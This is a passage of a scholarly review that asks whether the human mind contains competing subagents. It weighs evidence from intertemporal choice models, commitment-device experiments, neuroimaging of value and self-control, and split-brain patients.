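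Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 model also has a long-run self and a series of short-run selves. All of them get the same enjoyment from each moment's experiences, but the short-run selves ignore the future. The long-run self can change what a short-run self wants, but doing so lowers utility. Fudenberg and Levine showed that the resulting choices are the same as if one agent maximised her lifetime utility minus the utility lost to self-control, so choices alone cannot show that there are two kinds of self.

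Gosselin, Lotz and Wambst (2015), in *From Rationality to Irrationality*, object that a succession of temporary selves cannot explain lasting patterns of self-defeating behaviour. They propose three permanent agents, the conscious, the unconscious and the body, that act at the same time. In their example, a rested and well-fed student becomes sleepy or hungry whenever he starts to study, because his unconscious regards studying as harmful. Each agent sees the others' actions one period late, so short-sighted agents keep undoing each other's last move, and the student's behaviour goes back and forth.

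The subagents in this model exist at the same time and have separate goals, but they don't negotiate. The unconscious manipulates the other two, and neither knows it exists. The model is also purely mathematical, and the theorist decides how much studying the unconscious wants. Without independent evidence of that amount, the student's distraction cannot confirm the model.

In 2001 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained temptation without dividing the person at all. Their agent has preferences over menus as well as over the options on them. She values a menu S at

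max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(y)],

where x and y can be any options on S. Here u measures how good an option would be if it were the only one, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose that for salad u is 6 and v is 0, and for a burger u is 3 and v is 2. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 6 to her, and one that serves only burgers is worth 3. If both dishes are available, she picks the salad, because 6 + 0 is more than 3 + 2, but resisting the burger costs her 2, so the menu is worth 4. She would therefore pay to eat at a place without burgers even though she never orders one.

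A hyperbolic discounter who correctly expected to order the salad would have no reason to pay for a smaller menu. Séverine Toussaert used this difference in a 2018 experiment in which people did a tedious task and could be tempted to stop and read a story. Between a quarter and a third of participants preferred to have no access to the story even though they expected to resist it. When Toussaert gave such people access anyway, nearly all resisted. So they didn't prefer the smaller menu because they feared a later self would overrule them. The result fits a continuing struggle between two subagents, but Gul and Pesendorfer's single-agent model also predicts it.

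### Averaging patient and impatient members

Coexisting subagents can also produce preference reversals, even if each one's preferences never change. Suppose a person has two subagents, one patient and one impatient, that both discount exponentially. For each period of delay, the patient one multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 and the impatient one by 0.5. The person values the reward at the average of their two valuations.

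| Delay | Patient | Impatient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 period | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 periods | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 3 periods | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 |

Averaged across a patient and an impatient subagent, a reward of 10 now is worth more than 13 next period (10 versus 9.1), but 13 in three periods is worth more than 10 in two (5.55 versus 5.30). The patient subagent prefers 13 in both cases, and the impatient one prefers 10 in both. The averaged preference reverses because the impatient subagent values both rewards very little when they are far away, so the patient one has more influence on the average.

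Jackson and Yariv (2012), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this happens whenever a group adds up the utilities of members who discount at different constant rates. The group always becomes more patient about more distant choices. They apply the result to committees and households, and also to several motives within one person. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward after a delay of D is 1/(1 + D). This is the hyperbolic curve with k = 1, so a group of exponential discounters can make the same choices as one of Ainslie's hyperbolic discounters.

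A group that does not add up its members' utilities runs into a similar problem. Jackson and Yariv consider any rule that is time-consistent and respects unanimity, meaning that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. They prove that if the members all have different discount factors, one of them must be a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

Using an average discount factor doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, for example, that one member cares only about today (a factor of 0), another cares equally about every day (a factor of 1), and the group uses 0.5.

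| Plan | Today | Tomorrow | Day after | Factor 0 | Factor 1 | Factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Second | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.70 |

Both members prefer the second plan, but the group picks the first. Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv show that any voting rule will produce cyclic preferences for some combinations of discount factors, unless it lets one member overrule all the others.

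The theorem assumes that the group judges the future by the same rule every day. The patient and impatient subagents could avoid a reversal by agreeing in advance to change their weights. To keep to the original plan after two periods, they would need weights in the ratio 0.81 to 0.25, which gives the patient subagent about 76% of the influence. A reward of 13 one period later would then be worth 10.5, so the person would still choose it over an immediate 10. The impatient subagent would then want to reopen the deal, so this kind of contract, like the one Wentworth and Lorell propose, would need enforcement.

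A single agent who is unsure whether a promised reward will arrive can discount rewards exactly as the two subagents do. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a promise has a 90% chance or a 50% chance of surviving each period. She then multiplies the value of a reward by 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. If she chooses a reward of 13 in three periods over 10 in two, however, she won't change her mind two periods later. If the promise has survived until then, she has good reason to think it is the more reliable kind, and she will wait for the 13.

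To find out whether people change their minds, researchers have to ask them again later, not only compare their answers about near and distant rewards on a single day. In an experiment Yoram Halevy published in 2015, at least half of the participants kept to their original choices. About half of those who changed their minds had been equally patient about near and distant rewards when asked on a single day. Some changes of mind must therefore have a cause other than a hyperbolic curve or an average of fixed discount rates.

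### Do people bundle their choices?

Ainslie's theory predicts that people become more patient when they see a choice as one of a series. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this in 2001 by offering college students a choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. The rewards were money in one experiment and food in another. As Ainslie and Monterosso report, students chose the later reward more often when a single decision fixed what they would get in each of five weeks. The increase was smaller when the experimenters only suggested that today's choice might predict later ones.

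The effect of that suggestion is the most direct evidence for precedents, but it is open to doubt. Ainslie and colleagues criticise the experiment, even though it supports Ainslie's theory. The experimenters told students that their current choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. This is the hypothesis under test, so some students may have behaved as they thought the experimenters wanted. The experimenters also told students that they would make further choices later, but never asked them to make any.

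Ainslie and colleagues had 230 students choose between money that day and a larger sum 28 days later. Some saw each choice alone, and others saw it beside one or two matching choices that began 35 and 70 days later. Exponential discounting best described an estimated 29.5% of choices when students saw them alone and 73.7% when they saw them together.

This shows that the students chose more consistently, but not that they chose more patiently. Their estimated discount rates were higher when they saw several choices together, though not significantly. Students may also give the same answer to two similar choices shown side by side because it is easier. Because they made all the choices on the same day, they did not need to predict what a later self would do. The experiment therefore supports bundling but provides little evidence of a bargain between successive selves.

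Bundling can occur without any personal rule. When Ainslie and Monterosso gave eight rats a choice between sugar water now and more of it three seconds later, all eight were more willing to wait if each choice fixed the next three rewards. The rats presumably weren't setting precedents for themselves. Their choices fit the way hyperbolically discounted values add up, which is only one step of Ainslie's theory.

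Thinking about future choices can weaken self-control. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 80 students a free film rental. Of those who expected only one film, 57.5% chose a lowbrow film, such as a broad comedy, over a highbrow one. Of those who expected another free film the following week, 80% chose the lowbrow film. Khan and Dhar argue that the second group felt less guilty because they assumed they would choose a highbrow film next time.

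In Ainslie's terms, these students were relaxing tonight on the assumption that they would work tomorrow. His theory can accommodate them, since a choice works as a precedent only if the person sees it as one. But a theorist then has to say in advance when people will treat a choice as a precedent and when as an exception.

People may also overlook connections between their choices. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) found that in experiments on investing, sharing and shopping, 74% of participants were best described as treating each choice separately, and only 13% as considering the choices together. The experiments did not involve temptation, but they are some evidence that people don't bundle their choices automatically.

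### Paying to restrict oneself

A commitment device is a way for a person to restrict or penalise her own later choices. Ainslie and Monterosso describe pigeons that used one. The pigeons always took a small amount of food immediately over a larger amount later, but some would peck a key beforehand if doing so removed the small, immediate option. When the key was available, both rewards were still some way off, so the larger one had the higher discounted value. A pigeon with one hyperbolic discount curve would choose this way without any negotiation.

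Field experiments have found that some people also choose to restrict themselves. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a Philippine bank that offered 710 clients a savings account they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, yet 28% of the clients opened it. After a year, the average savings of all 710 had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of a control group. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed a preference reversal were more likely to open the account, as we would expect if they wanted protection from their later selves.

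Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account that returned their deposits after six months if they passed a urine test for nicotine and gave the money to charity if they failed. Only 11% signed up, but the people who received the offer, including those who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. The difference was still there in surprise tests after a year.

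Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) let data-entry workers in India set themselves a daily target. Missing the target halved their pay per item, and reaching it earned them nothing extra. Workers chose such a contract about a third of the time, and being offered one raised output by about 2%. Workers put in more effort as payday approached, and those whose effort rose most benefited more from the contracts. This links the demand for commitment to a measurable self-control problem.

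People often choose commitments that harm them. In the field experiment in *When Commitment Fails*, people on low incomes designed their own savings plans and set their own penalties for missing a payment. Average bank savings rose considerably, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set penalties too small to keep them saving.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, raise a more serious doubt about whether taking up a commitment shows a desire for self-control at all. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between receiving $80 for certain and receiving it only if they visited the gym often enough over four weeks. The conditional payment can never be worth more money, so choosing it looks like a wish to bind oneself. The share who chose it was 64% for a target of 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

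Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on condition that they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose such a contract, although few people need help going less. About half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less. A patient subagent might want more exercise and a lazy one less, but neither has a reason to accept both contracts. The researchers ruled out confusion between the two kinds of contract and concluded that people misjudge what such offers are worth.

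Two other results support this conclusion. Telling members that people at their gym tended to overestimate their future visits made them less likely to commit to going more, although awareness of a self-control problem might be expected to make people want more protection from it. The researchers also estimated that members who accepted the contracts had no greater self-control problems than those who refused. On average, people who committed to going more were $8 to $19 worse off, depending on the target.

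The same study gives better evidence that people want to change their future behaviour. A member who expects to visit the gym eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay $10, she must also value the additional visits that the extra dollar would lead her to make. On average, members valued each additional visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00. This method is less vulnerable to errors than the contracts, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out in the average.

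### Successive selves or simultaneous subagents

Carrera and colleagues model gym members as giving anything that happens after today only a fraction β of the weight it would otherwise have. They estimate that β is 0.55 on average, while members believe it is 0.84. The 0.55 could describe one person whose preferences shift as the future becomes the present, or a weighted average of a planner with 55% of the influence, who discounts at a constant rate, and a doer with 45%, who cares only about today. Both readings assign the same value to every sequence of rewards, and neither explains why members overestimate β.

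The readings do differ in what they imply about the times between temptations. If a person's preferences shift over time, no part of her objects on Monday to her plan to work on Thursday. If she contains a patient and an impatient subagent, the impatient one already objects weakly on Monday, and under a veto rule a weak objection is enough. A subagent with a discount factor of 0.5 values 10 in two periods at 2.5 and 13 in three periods at 1.6, so it would never let her bind herself to wait for the 13. A committee that averages its members' valuations would accept the same restriction. To the extent that people want commitment devices, this counts against a veto committee, unless its impatient member cares only about today and so has no reason to object.

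A single utility function with noise cannot easily explain why people's preferences tend to reverse in one direction, or why gym members would pay to change their own behaviour. Some division between a person's present and future interests explains both better. The evidence that these interests bargain through precedents is much thinner and depends mainly on how students responded to a suggestion in one flawed experiment. These studies do not require the interests to belong to subagents that exist at the same time. Scott-Kakures (2002), reviewing Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, describes the competitors in Ainslie's theory as "temporally distinct populations" of interests, which a single agent can produce if its preferences shift over time.

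## Evidence from the brain

Much of the human evidence about the mechanism reading comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of activity in each part of the brain. Researchers have used it to investigate whether a healthy brain holds several competing valuations or a single one that guides choice.

A brain system should meet three conditions to count as a subagent. First, it needs its own objective, meaning a ranking of outcomes that would still differ from other systems' rankings if they all had the same information. Second, it needs its own means of pursuing that objective, so that its activity changes what the person does. Third, it must respond to concessions, for example by driving the person less strongly toward rest tonight if other systems reliably leave Saturday free. Finding two active regions would therefore not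 be enough to establish two subagents.

Body temperature shows why the last condition matters. The system that controls it has something like an objective, about 37°C, and makes a person sweat or shiver to maintain it, whatever else she is trying to do. But it cannot trade a chill now for more warmth later. A brain made up of such systems could contain many conflicts without any negotiation.

### Money now and money later

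In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen reported that separate brain systems value immediate and delayed rewards. They began with a formula that economists use to describe impatience. A reward worth u today is worth

βδᵗu

after a delay of t. Here δ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps over each period of delay, and β, as in the gym study, is the weight given to anything that isn't immediate. The team proposed that β reflects the limbic system, a set of structures involved in emotion and reward, and that δ reflects the lateral prefrontal cortex and connected areas, which support planning. The proposal gives the dual-self models a possible location in the brain.

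Fourteen people chose between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones while in a scanner. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the earlier one was available that day, in two weeks or in a month. At the end, each person received the sum they had chosen in one randomly selected decision.

The team first looked for regions that were more active when one of the sums was available that day. They found the ventral striatum, which responds to reward, along with parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. They then looked for regions that were equally active whatever the delay, and excluded those, such as the visual cortex, that did not respond more to harder decisions. This left parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex.

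If the two sets of regions push people towards opposite choices, their relative activity should vary with what people choose. When people chose a larger sum later over a smaller sum that day, the second set was more active than the first. When they chose the smaller sum, the two sets were about equally active.

But an immediate sum also makes a menu more valuable, so a single value signal could account for the activity in the first set of regions. Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.05 per day. She values $20 today at $20 and $25 in two weeks at $14.70. If both payments move back by four weeks, they are worth $8.30 and $8.10 to her. A region whose activity was proportional to a menu's total value would respond about twice as strongly to the first menu, even if immediacy itself had no effect on it.

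Kable and Glimcher distinguished between the two explanations in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007). They estimated ten people's discount rates from their choices, then scanned the participants' brains as they made more choices. Each choice was between a fixed immediate sum and another sum that varied in amount and delay. Because the immediate sum never changed, it could not explain why brain activity rose or fell from one choice to the next.

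If the first set of regions valued mainly immediate rewards, its activity should have fallen faster with delay than the person's own valuations did. Instead, activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed the value that each person's choices implied, falling slowly with delay in patient people and quickly in impatient ones. Kable and Glimcher's second study, published in 2010, included choices in which both sums were delayed. The same regions tracked value whether or not an immediate reward was available.

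Later results are mixed. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the original finding to thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes. In *Delay discounting without decision-making*, people classified rewards without choosing between them, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum did not differ between delays of 10 and 100 days. A pure value signal should have differed, unless people ignored the length of the delay because they had no decision to make.

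Other studies fit a single value signal better. *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* reports that the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active when adolescents chose the later reward than when they chose the earlier one. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, a meta-analysis, found that the regions involved in impulsive choices largely overlap with those that track value. It found no region that was consistently more active when people chose to wait.

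On balance, the evidence favours Kable and Glimcher, though immediacy may have some effect of its own. A region whose activity reflects patience in patient people and impatience in impatient people does not seem to have an impatient objective, so it fails the first condition. This counts against subagents in separate regions, but not against two groups of neurons intermingled in the same region. Each point in an fMRI image averages over a great many neurons, and Jackson and Yariv showed that averaging patient and impatient valuations can produce a hyperbolic curve.

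### From an active region to a motive

McClure and his co-authors connected the limbic regions with impatience partly because earlier research had linked them to impulsive behaviour. Inferring what someone feels or wants from the fact that a region is active is called reverse inference, and it is unreliable when the region responds to many things. Suppose a region is active in 80% of situations where people feel tempted and 40% of other situations, and people feel tempted one time in five. The chance that someone is tempted, given that the region is active, is

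(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 1/3.

Temptation doubles the chance of activity, but two out of three active cases involve no temptation. The ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex respond to food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, so activity there is weak evidence of which of these a person is after. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex is also hard to interpret because it increases during hard decisions, and McClure's participants may have found waiting harder than taking the money immediately.

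Interfering with a region gives stronger evidence that it affects choice, but still doesn't show that the region has a motive. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* describes an experiment that used magnetic stimulation to disrupt this area, which is towards the back of the brain. The results suggest that the area helps people wait by focusing their attention on their own future. If so, it would be necessary for patience, but it could supply information used to value the options without having a preference between them.

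### Self-control as a change of weights

If separate subagents exist, they should be easiest to find when someone resists temptation. In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned people who said they were dieting. *Computational approaches to predicting treatment response to obesity using neuroimaging* describes the task as a choice between a reference food of average taste and healthiness and another food that varied in both. Hare and his co-authors recall in *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* that successful dieters considered both health and taste, whereas unsuccessful ones chose mainly by taste.

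Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that tracks value, likewise reflected both health and taste in successful dieters but only taste in the others. When successful dieters refused a tasty but unhealthy food, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up and towards the side, was more active and seemed to influence this value signal.

On this account, self-control changes how much each attribute counts. Suppose cake scores 2 for taste and −2 for health, the reference food scores 0 for both, and taste has a weight of 1. If health has a weight of 0.2, the cake is worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, and the dieter takes it. If the weight rises to 1.2, the cake is worth 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and she refuses. She makes a single valuation in each case, so no subagent has to prevail over another. The dorsolateral region would be able to change her choice, but a single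 agent that paid more attention to health would produce the same shift.

*Can we have a second helping?*, a preregistered replication of the experiment, again found that the ventromedial region integrates taste and health, but did not find strong support for the dorsolateral region's role in self-control. *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success* found that overlapping regions responded to a food's healthiness, taste and overall value. Together, these results provide stronger evidence for a single value signal than for a separate controller.

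*Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* comes closer to showing two valuations at once. It suggests that when a person tries to choose food by criteria other than taste, the ventromedial region sometimes keeps responding to taste, while the dorsolateral region represents value according to her current goal. The effort seemed to have little effect on her choices once she stopped trying. This pattern might reflect a conflict between two rankings, but it does not show that the dorsolateral region has a lasting ranking of its own, because that region's response changed with the person's goal.

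### A common currency

The dieting results rely on the idea that the brain can put very different things on one scale. In a 2012 review, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that it does, and that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represents the values of different kinds of reward in a common currency. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defines a common currency as a single continuous scale that shows how much better one option is than another, not just which is better.

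Some of the best evidence concerns how much of one good people will give up for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which questions whether people have a common currency for value, describes a study in which activity in part of this region tracked how much money people would give up to see attractive faces. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) had people choose between a safe option and a lottery, which was presented either visually or aloud. A computer program trained on brain activity from the visual trials could predict the value of lotteries that people only heard, and training on the auditory trials likewise allowed it to predict the value of lotteries they saw. According to *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, the ventromedial region also responds to relative value, whether people are choosing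 between delays or between risks.

*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 review, describes recordings from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. These neurons respond to a smell associated with a particular juice, but their response weakens once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The smell is the same, so the change suggests that the neurons register how much the juice is worth to the animal at the time.

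The evidence that animals need these signals to choose is less consistent. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments in which electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex altered choices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off part of the same region in animals had no effect on what they chose. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other regions also represent value and that interfering with them affects choice. The brain may therefore use a common currency that is represented across several regions.

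A common currency fits Ainslie's market of interests, or a single agent who adds up the pros and cons, much better than it fits a committee whose members have absolute vetoes.

### The case against value signals

In 2021 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not need to compute the value of options. One of their examples is a policy gradient method, in which a learner begins with some probability of taking each action, tries the actions, and raises the probability of those that lead to more reward. In rock, paper, scissors it would end up playing each move a third of the time, but these probabilities are not estimates of what each move is worth.

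Sripada replies that such a learner still uses value while it learns. To decide how far to raise or lower each probability, it must combine different kinds of reward, such as food and safety, into one total. The learner needs this common currency during learning but doesn't have to use it again when it chooses.

Hayden and Niv also point to heuristics, which are shortcuts that let a person choose without valuing every option in full. Someone buying a car might reject all those without enough seats, then all those that cost too much, and so on until only one remains. Sripada accepts that a person who does this isn't comparing the cars' overall values. But people tend to change shortcuts to suit the problem, and he cites experiments in which a model that learns the value of each shortcut predicted these changes better than simpler models. On his account, people choose a shortcut by comparing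 the likely benefits of each one with the time and effort it takes.

Sripada's defence makes the common currency harder to refute, because it allows value to operate at the moment of choice, during earlier learning or in the selection of a shortcut. He accepts that evidence could show that a particular domain has no common currency. Whether he is right matters little for the subagent hypothesis, because a brain without value signals might follow rules or habits, which need not belong to an agent with its own goals.

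### Decisions spread across the brain

In 2012, Paul Cisek proposed that the brain makes decisions through what he called a distributed consensus. As *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game* summarises it, the brain prepares several possible actions in parallel, and the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum) and other areas all influence how these actions compete. The decision is made when one area commits to an action strongly enough for the others to commit to it too. The debate about value usually assumes instead that the brain first decides what is best and then acts on it.

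This process of choosing an action resembles a committee more than a single ruler, but the competitors are actions, such as reaching left or right, and they need not represent different goals. A thirsty animal facing two identical bowls of water has two competing actions but only one goal. Brain areas can also reach a consensus without bargaining or initial agreement, because activity in one area can shift another away from the action it was preparing.

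Large-scale recordings from mice support the view that many brain areas take part in a decision. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) presents recordings from 279 brain areas in 139 mice, collected by 12 laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory collaboration. The mice saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. They got water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one.

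In the tenth of a second before the mouse turned the wheel, the activity of about 4% of neurons was related to the direction of the turn, even after the researchers allowed for what the mouse had seen. These neurons were spread over the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the results rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems produces the behaviour. A companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025), addresses how the brain represents the mouse's expectations about where the pattern will appear.

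The map doesn't show whether each area contributes separately to the decision. Reward-related activity was even more widespread, but much of it may have come from the mice licking up the water. *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* (Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues, 2025) reports that movement-related activity in more than 50,000 mouse neurons was stronger in areas that control the muscles more directly. Areas can therefore be active together and still do different jobs.

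The wheel task also gave the mice no reason for inner conflict, since every correct turn earned the same water. Decision-making can be distributed across 279 brain areas without those areas pursuing different goals. In a healthy brain, these areas communicate constantly, unlike the separated hemispheres of split-brain patients.

### Habits and plans

Habitual and goal-directed control are better candidates for two competing systems. A habitual, or model-free, system repeats actions that have led to reward. A goal-directed, or model-based, system uses knowledge of actions' consequences to work out which action is likely to bring reward now. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a two-step task to separate them.

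In each of 201 rounds, 17 adults first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other symbol had the reverse odds. Each screen showed two more options, and each option's chance of paying money drifted slowly between 25% and 75%.

The rare moves show which kind of control a person is using. Suppose she picks the symbol that usually leads to blue, lands on pink, and wins. A habit would make her more likely to pick the same symbol again. A planner would switch to the symbol that usually leads to pink, because if the win raises her estimate of pink's value by 20 points, that symbol gains 14 points and the one she picked gains only 6.

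| What happened last time | Habit | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, won | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual screen, lost | Switch | Switch |
| Rare screen, won | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare screen, lost | Switch | Repeat |

People's choices reflected both habit and planning. The best-fitting model added the two systems' valuations together, with a median weight of 61% on habit and 39% on planning. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* suggests that habits may instead be whole sequences of actions that a person repeats. If so, the task did reveal two kinds of behaviour, but the model misdescribes the system behind habits.

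Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both the habitual and the planning systems, although they had expected it to reflect only the habitual one. The signal reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices relied more on planning. The researchers take this as a challenge to the idea of a separate habitual learner, but they warn that an fMRI signal from the striatum probably mixes several causes, including input from the cortex. Animal studies give better evidence of separation, because damage to the areas that support one system can leave the other working. The two systems may therefore be able to influence behaviour separately while still exchanging information in a healthy brain.

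It is more doubtful that the two systems have different objectives. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* sets out the standard model of this task, in which both systems estimate the same quantity, the future reward from each action. They are like two advisers to one investor, one relying on past returns and the other studying the companies. The advisers may recommend different shares, but both want the investor to make money. If the chances of winning stopped changing and the person played for long enough, the two systems' recommendations would usually converge, whereas two agents with different utilities would go on disagreeing.

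An animal that has often pressed a lever for food may keep pressing after the food has lost its appeal. This can be explained by its habitual system not having learned yet that pressing no longer brings anything worthwhile. That explanation is simpler than treating the system as an agent that still wants the food, or wants to press. If the animal stops after enough disappointing presses, the system had an outdated estimate. If the animal keeps pressing however many times it is disappointed, an outdated estimate no longer explains this well, but the system might still be repeating a movement without ranking any outcomes.

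The way the brain resolves conflicts between the two systems doesn't look much like bargaining either. Models that add the systems' valuations with fixed weights leave no room for offers or refusals. Sripada describes other models in which the brain chooses which system to rely on by comparing the accuracy of planning with the time and effort it takes. He cites experiments by Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman in which higher rewards led people to plan more, but only in tasks where planning improved their results.

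This is how a manager would choose between a slow, careful employee and a quick one. The employees don't have to agree, and only the manager's objective determines the choice. To meet the condition about concessions, the habitual system would have to yield on one occasion and gain influence on another as a result. None of these studies reports such an exchange, nor does the research on delayed rewards and dieting.

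## Clinical cases and reports from therapy

Some people seem to contain more than one agent. After surgery that separates the two halves of the brain, a patient's hands may work against each other. People with dissociative identity disorder describe having several identities, and many therapy clients describe inner "parts" with their own fears and wishes. Such cases are evidence about ordinary people only if the parts have goals of their own and also exist in people without the surgery, disorder or therapy.

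### Questioning half a brain

The corpus callosum is a thick band of fibres connecting the brain's left and right hemispheres. Surgeons occasionally cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading from one hemisphere to the other. In 1860, the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that such a cut would turn one self into two, much as cutting a worm in half makes two worms (Schechter, 2018, *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*).

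Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand and sees the opposite half of the visual field, and in most people only the left one can produce speech. Researchers can therefore question the hemispheres separately by asking the patient to look at the centre of a screen, then flashing a word to one side too briefly for him to move his eyes. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who saw "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He said he had seen only "dog", and never reported a hot dog, but his left hand drew a fire.

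This shows that information did not pass between the hemispheres, but not that they wanted different things. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that a split brain is not a split mind unless each half has its own way of valuing events and setting goals. In *A Divided Mind* (1977), LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga tried to meet this challenge with the case of a boy known as P.S., whose right hemisphere understood language unusually well.

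Researchers asked P.S. questions aloud but left out the key word, which they flashed to his right hemisphere. He couldn't name the word, but he could answer by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. When they asked him this way which job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", but when he answered in speech, he said he wanted to be a draftsman.

P.S. also rated 16 words from 1 (good) to 7 (bad). He consistently rated them worse when the researchers flashed them to his right hemisphere than to his left. About a month later, he rated how much he liked 16 personally significant words on a five-point scale. The ratings from the two hemispheres matched for 12 words and differed by more than one point on only one.

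These answers are weak evidence of two stable sets of preferences. A passing mood may have caused the ratings to differ the first time. In the second test, the hemispheres' ratings of the word "drafting" were only one point apart, so the right hemisphere's choice of racing doesn't imply a dislike of drafting. A boy with an intact brain might also name different dream jobs at different times of day.

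LeDoux and colleagues report that P.S., a split-brain patient, was calm on a day when his two hemispheres' ratings agreed and hard to manage on a day when they disagreed. The disagreement may have upset him, or he may have been upset for some other reason that affected his ratings. They caution that his case shows what can exist in a brain, not what normally does.

### One perceiver or two

Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged the usual account after extensive tests of two patients. As expected, the patients could not compare objects shown on opposite sides. But they could report where an object was, and often what it was, with either hand or in speech, whichever side it appeared on, even when they were highly confident of their answers. The researchers concluded that the surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. *Visual integration across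 fixation*, a 2023 study of one patient, takes a similar view because he could still combine information from the two sides deliberately, although he no longer did so automatically.

Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that one hemisphere might be cueing the other. For example, a slight movement of the eyes or face when one hemisphere sees an object could signal its location to the other. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, add that information may travel through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact, and that each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. They came from both sides of the dispute but agreed that the evidence could not yet settle whether split-brain patients have one consciousness or two.

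Bekir and colleagues found clear signs of disconnection in three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum, but none in a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it. In one test, the experimenter touched a patient's finger where the patient couldn't see it, and the patient had to show which finger it was with either the same hand or the other one.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct with the same hand | Correct with the other hand |
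|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

Guessing would be right 20% to 25% of the time. The numbers are small, and NR did well with both hands in some other tasks. BT had also had about six years to recover before the team first tested him, so his brain may have reorganised around the remaining fibres. Brain scans support the main result. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found widespread coordination between the hemispheres in patients with some fibres left, and severe disruption only in those with none.

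If a centimetre of fibres is enough to unify a patient's responses, the hemispheres of an ordinary person, with the whole band intact, are unlikely to act independently. Even if P.S. did become two agents, the surgery could have created them, as in Fechner's example of the worm. But hemispheres that share information freely could still have competing goals, just as people who share all their information can want different things.

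Most of these tests also gave the hemispheres no reason to disagree, because each question had a right answer. In a game that de Haan and colleagues describe, a researcher flashed a number to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. Either two agents were cooperating, or one agent knew the number but had trouble saying it, and neither reading involves a conflict of interests.

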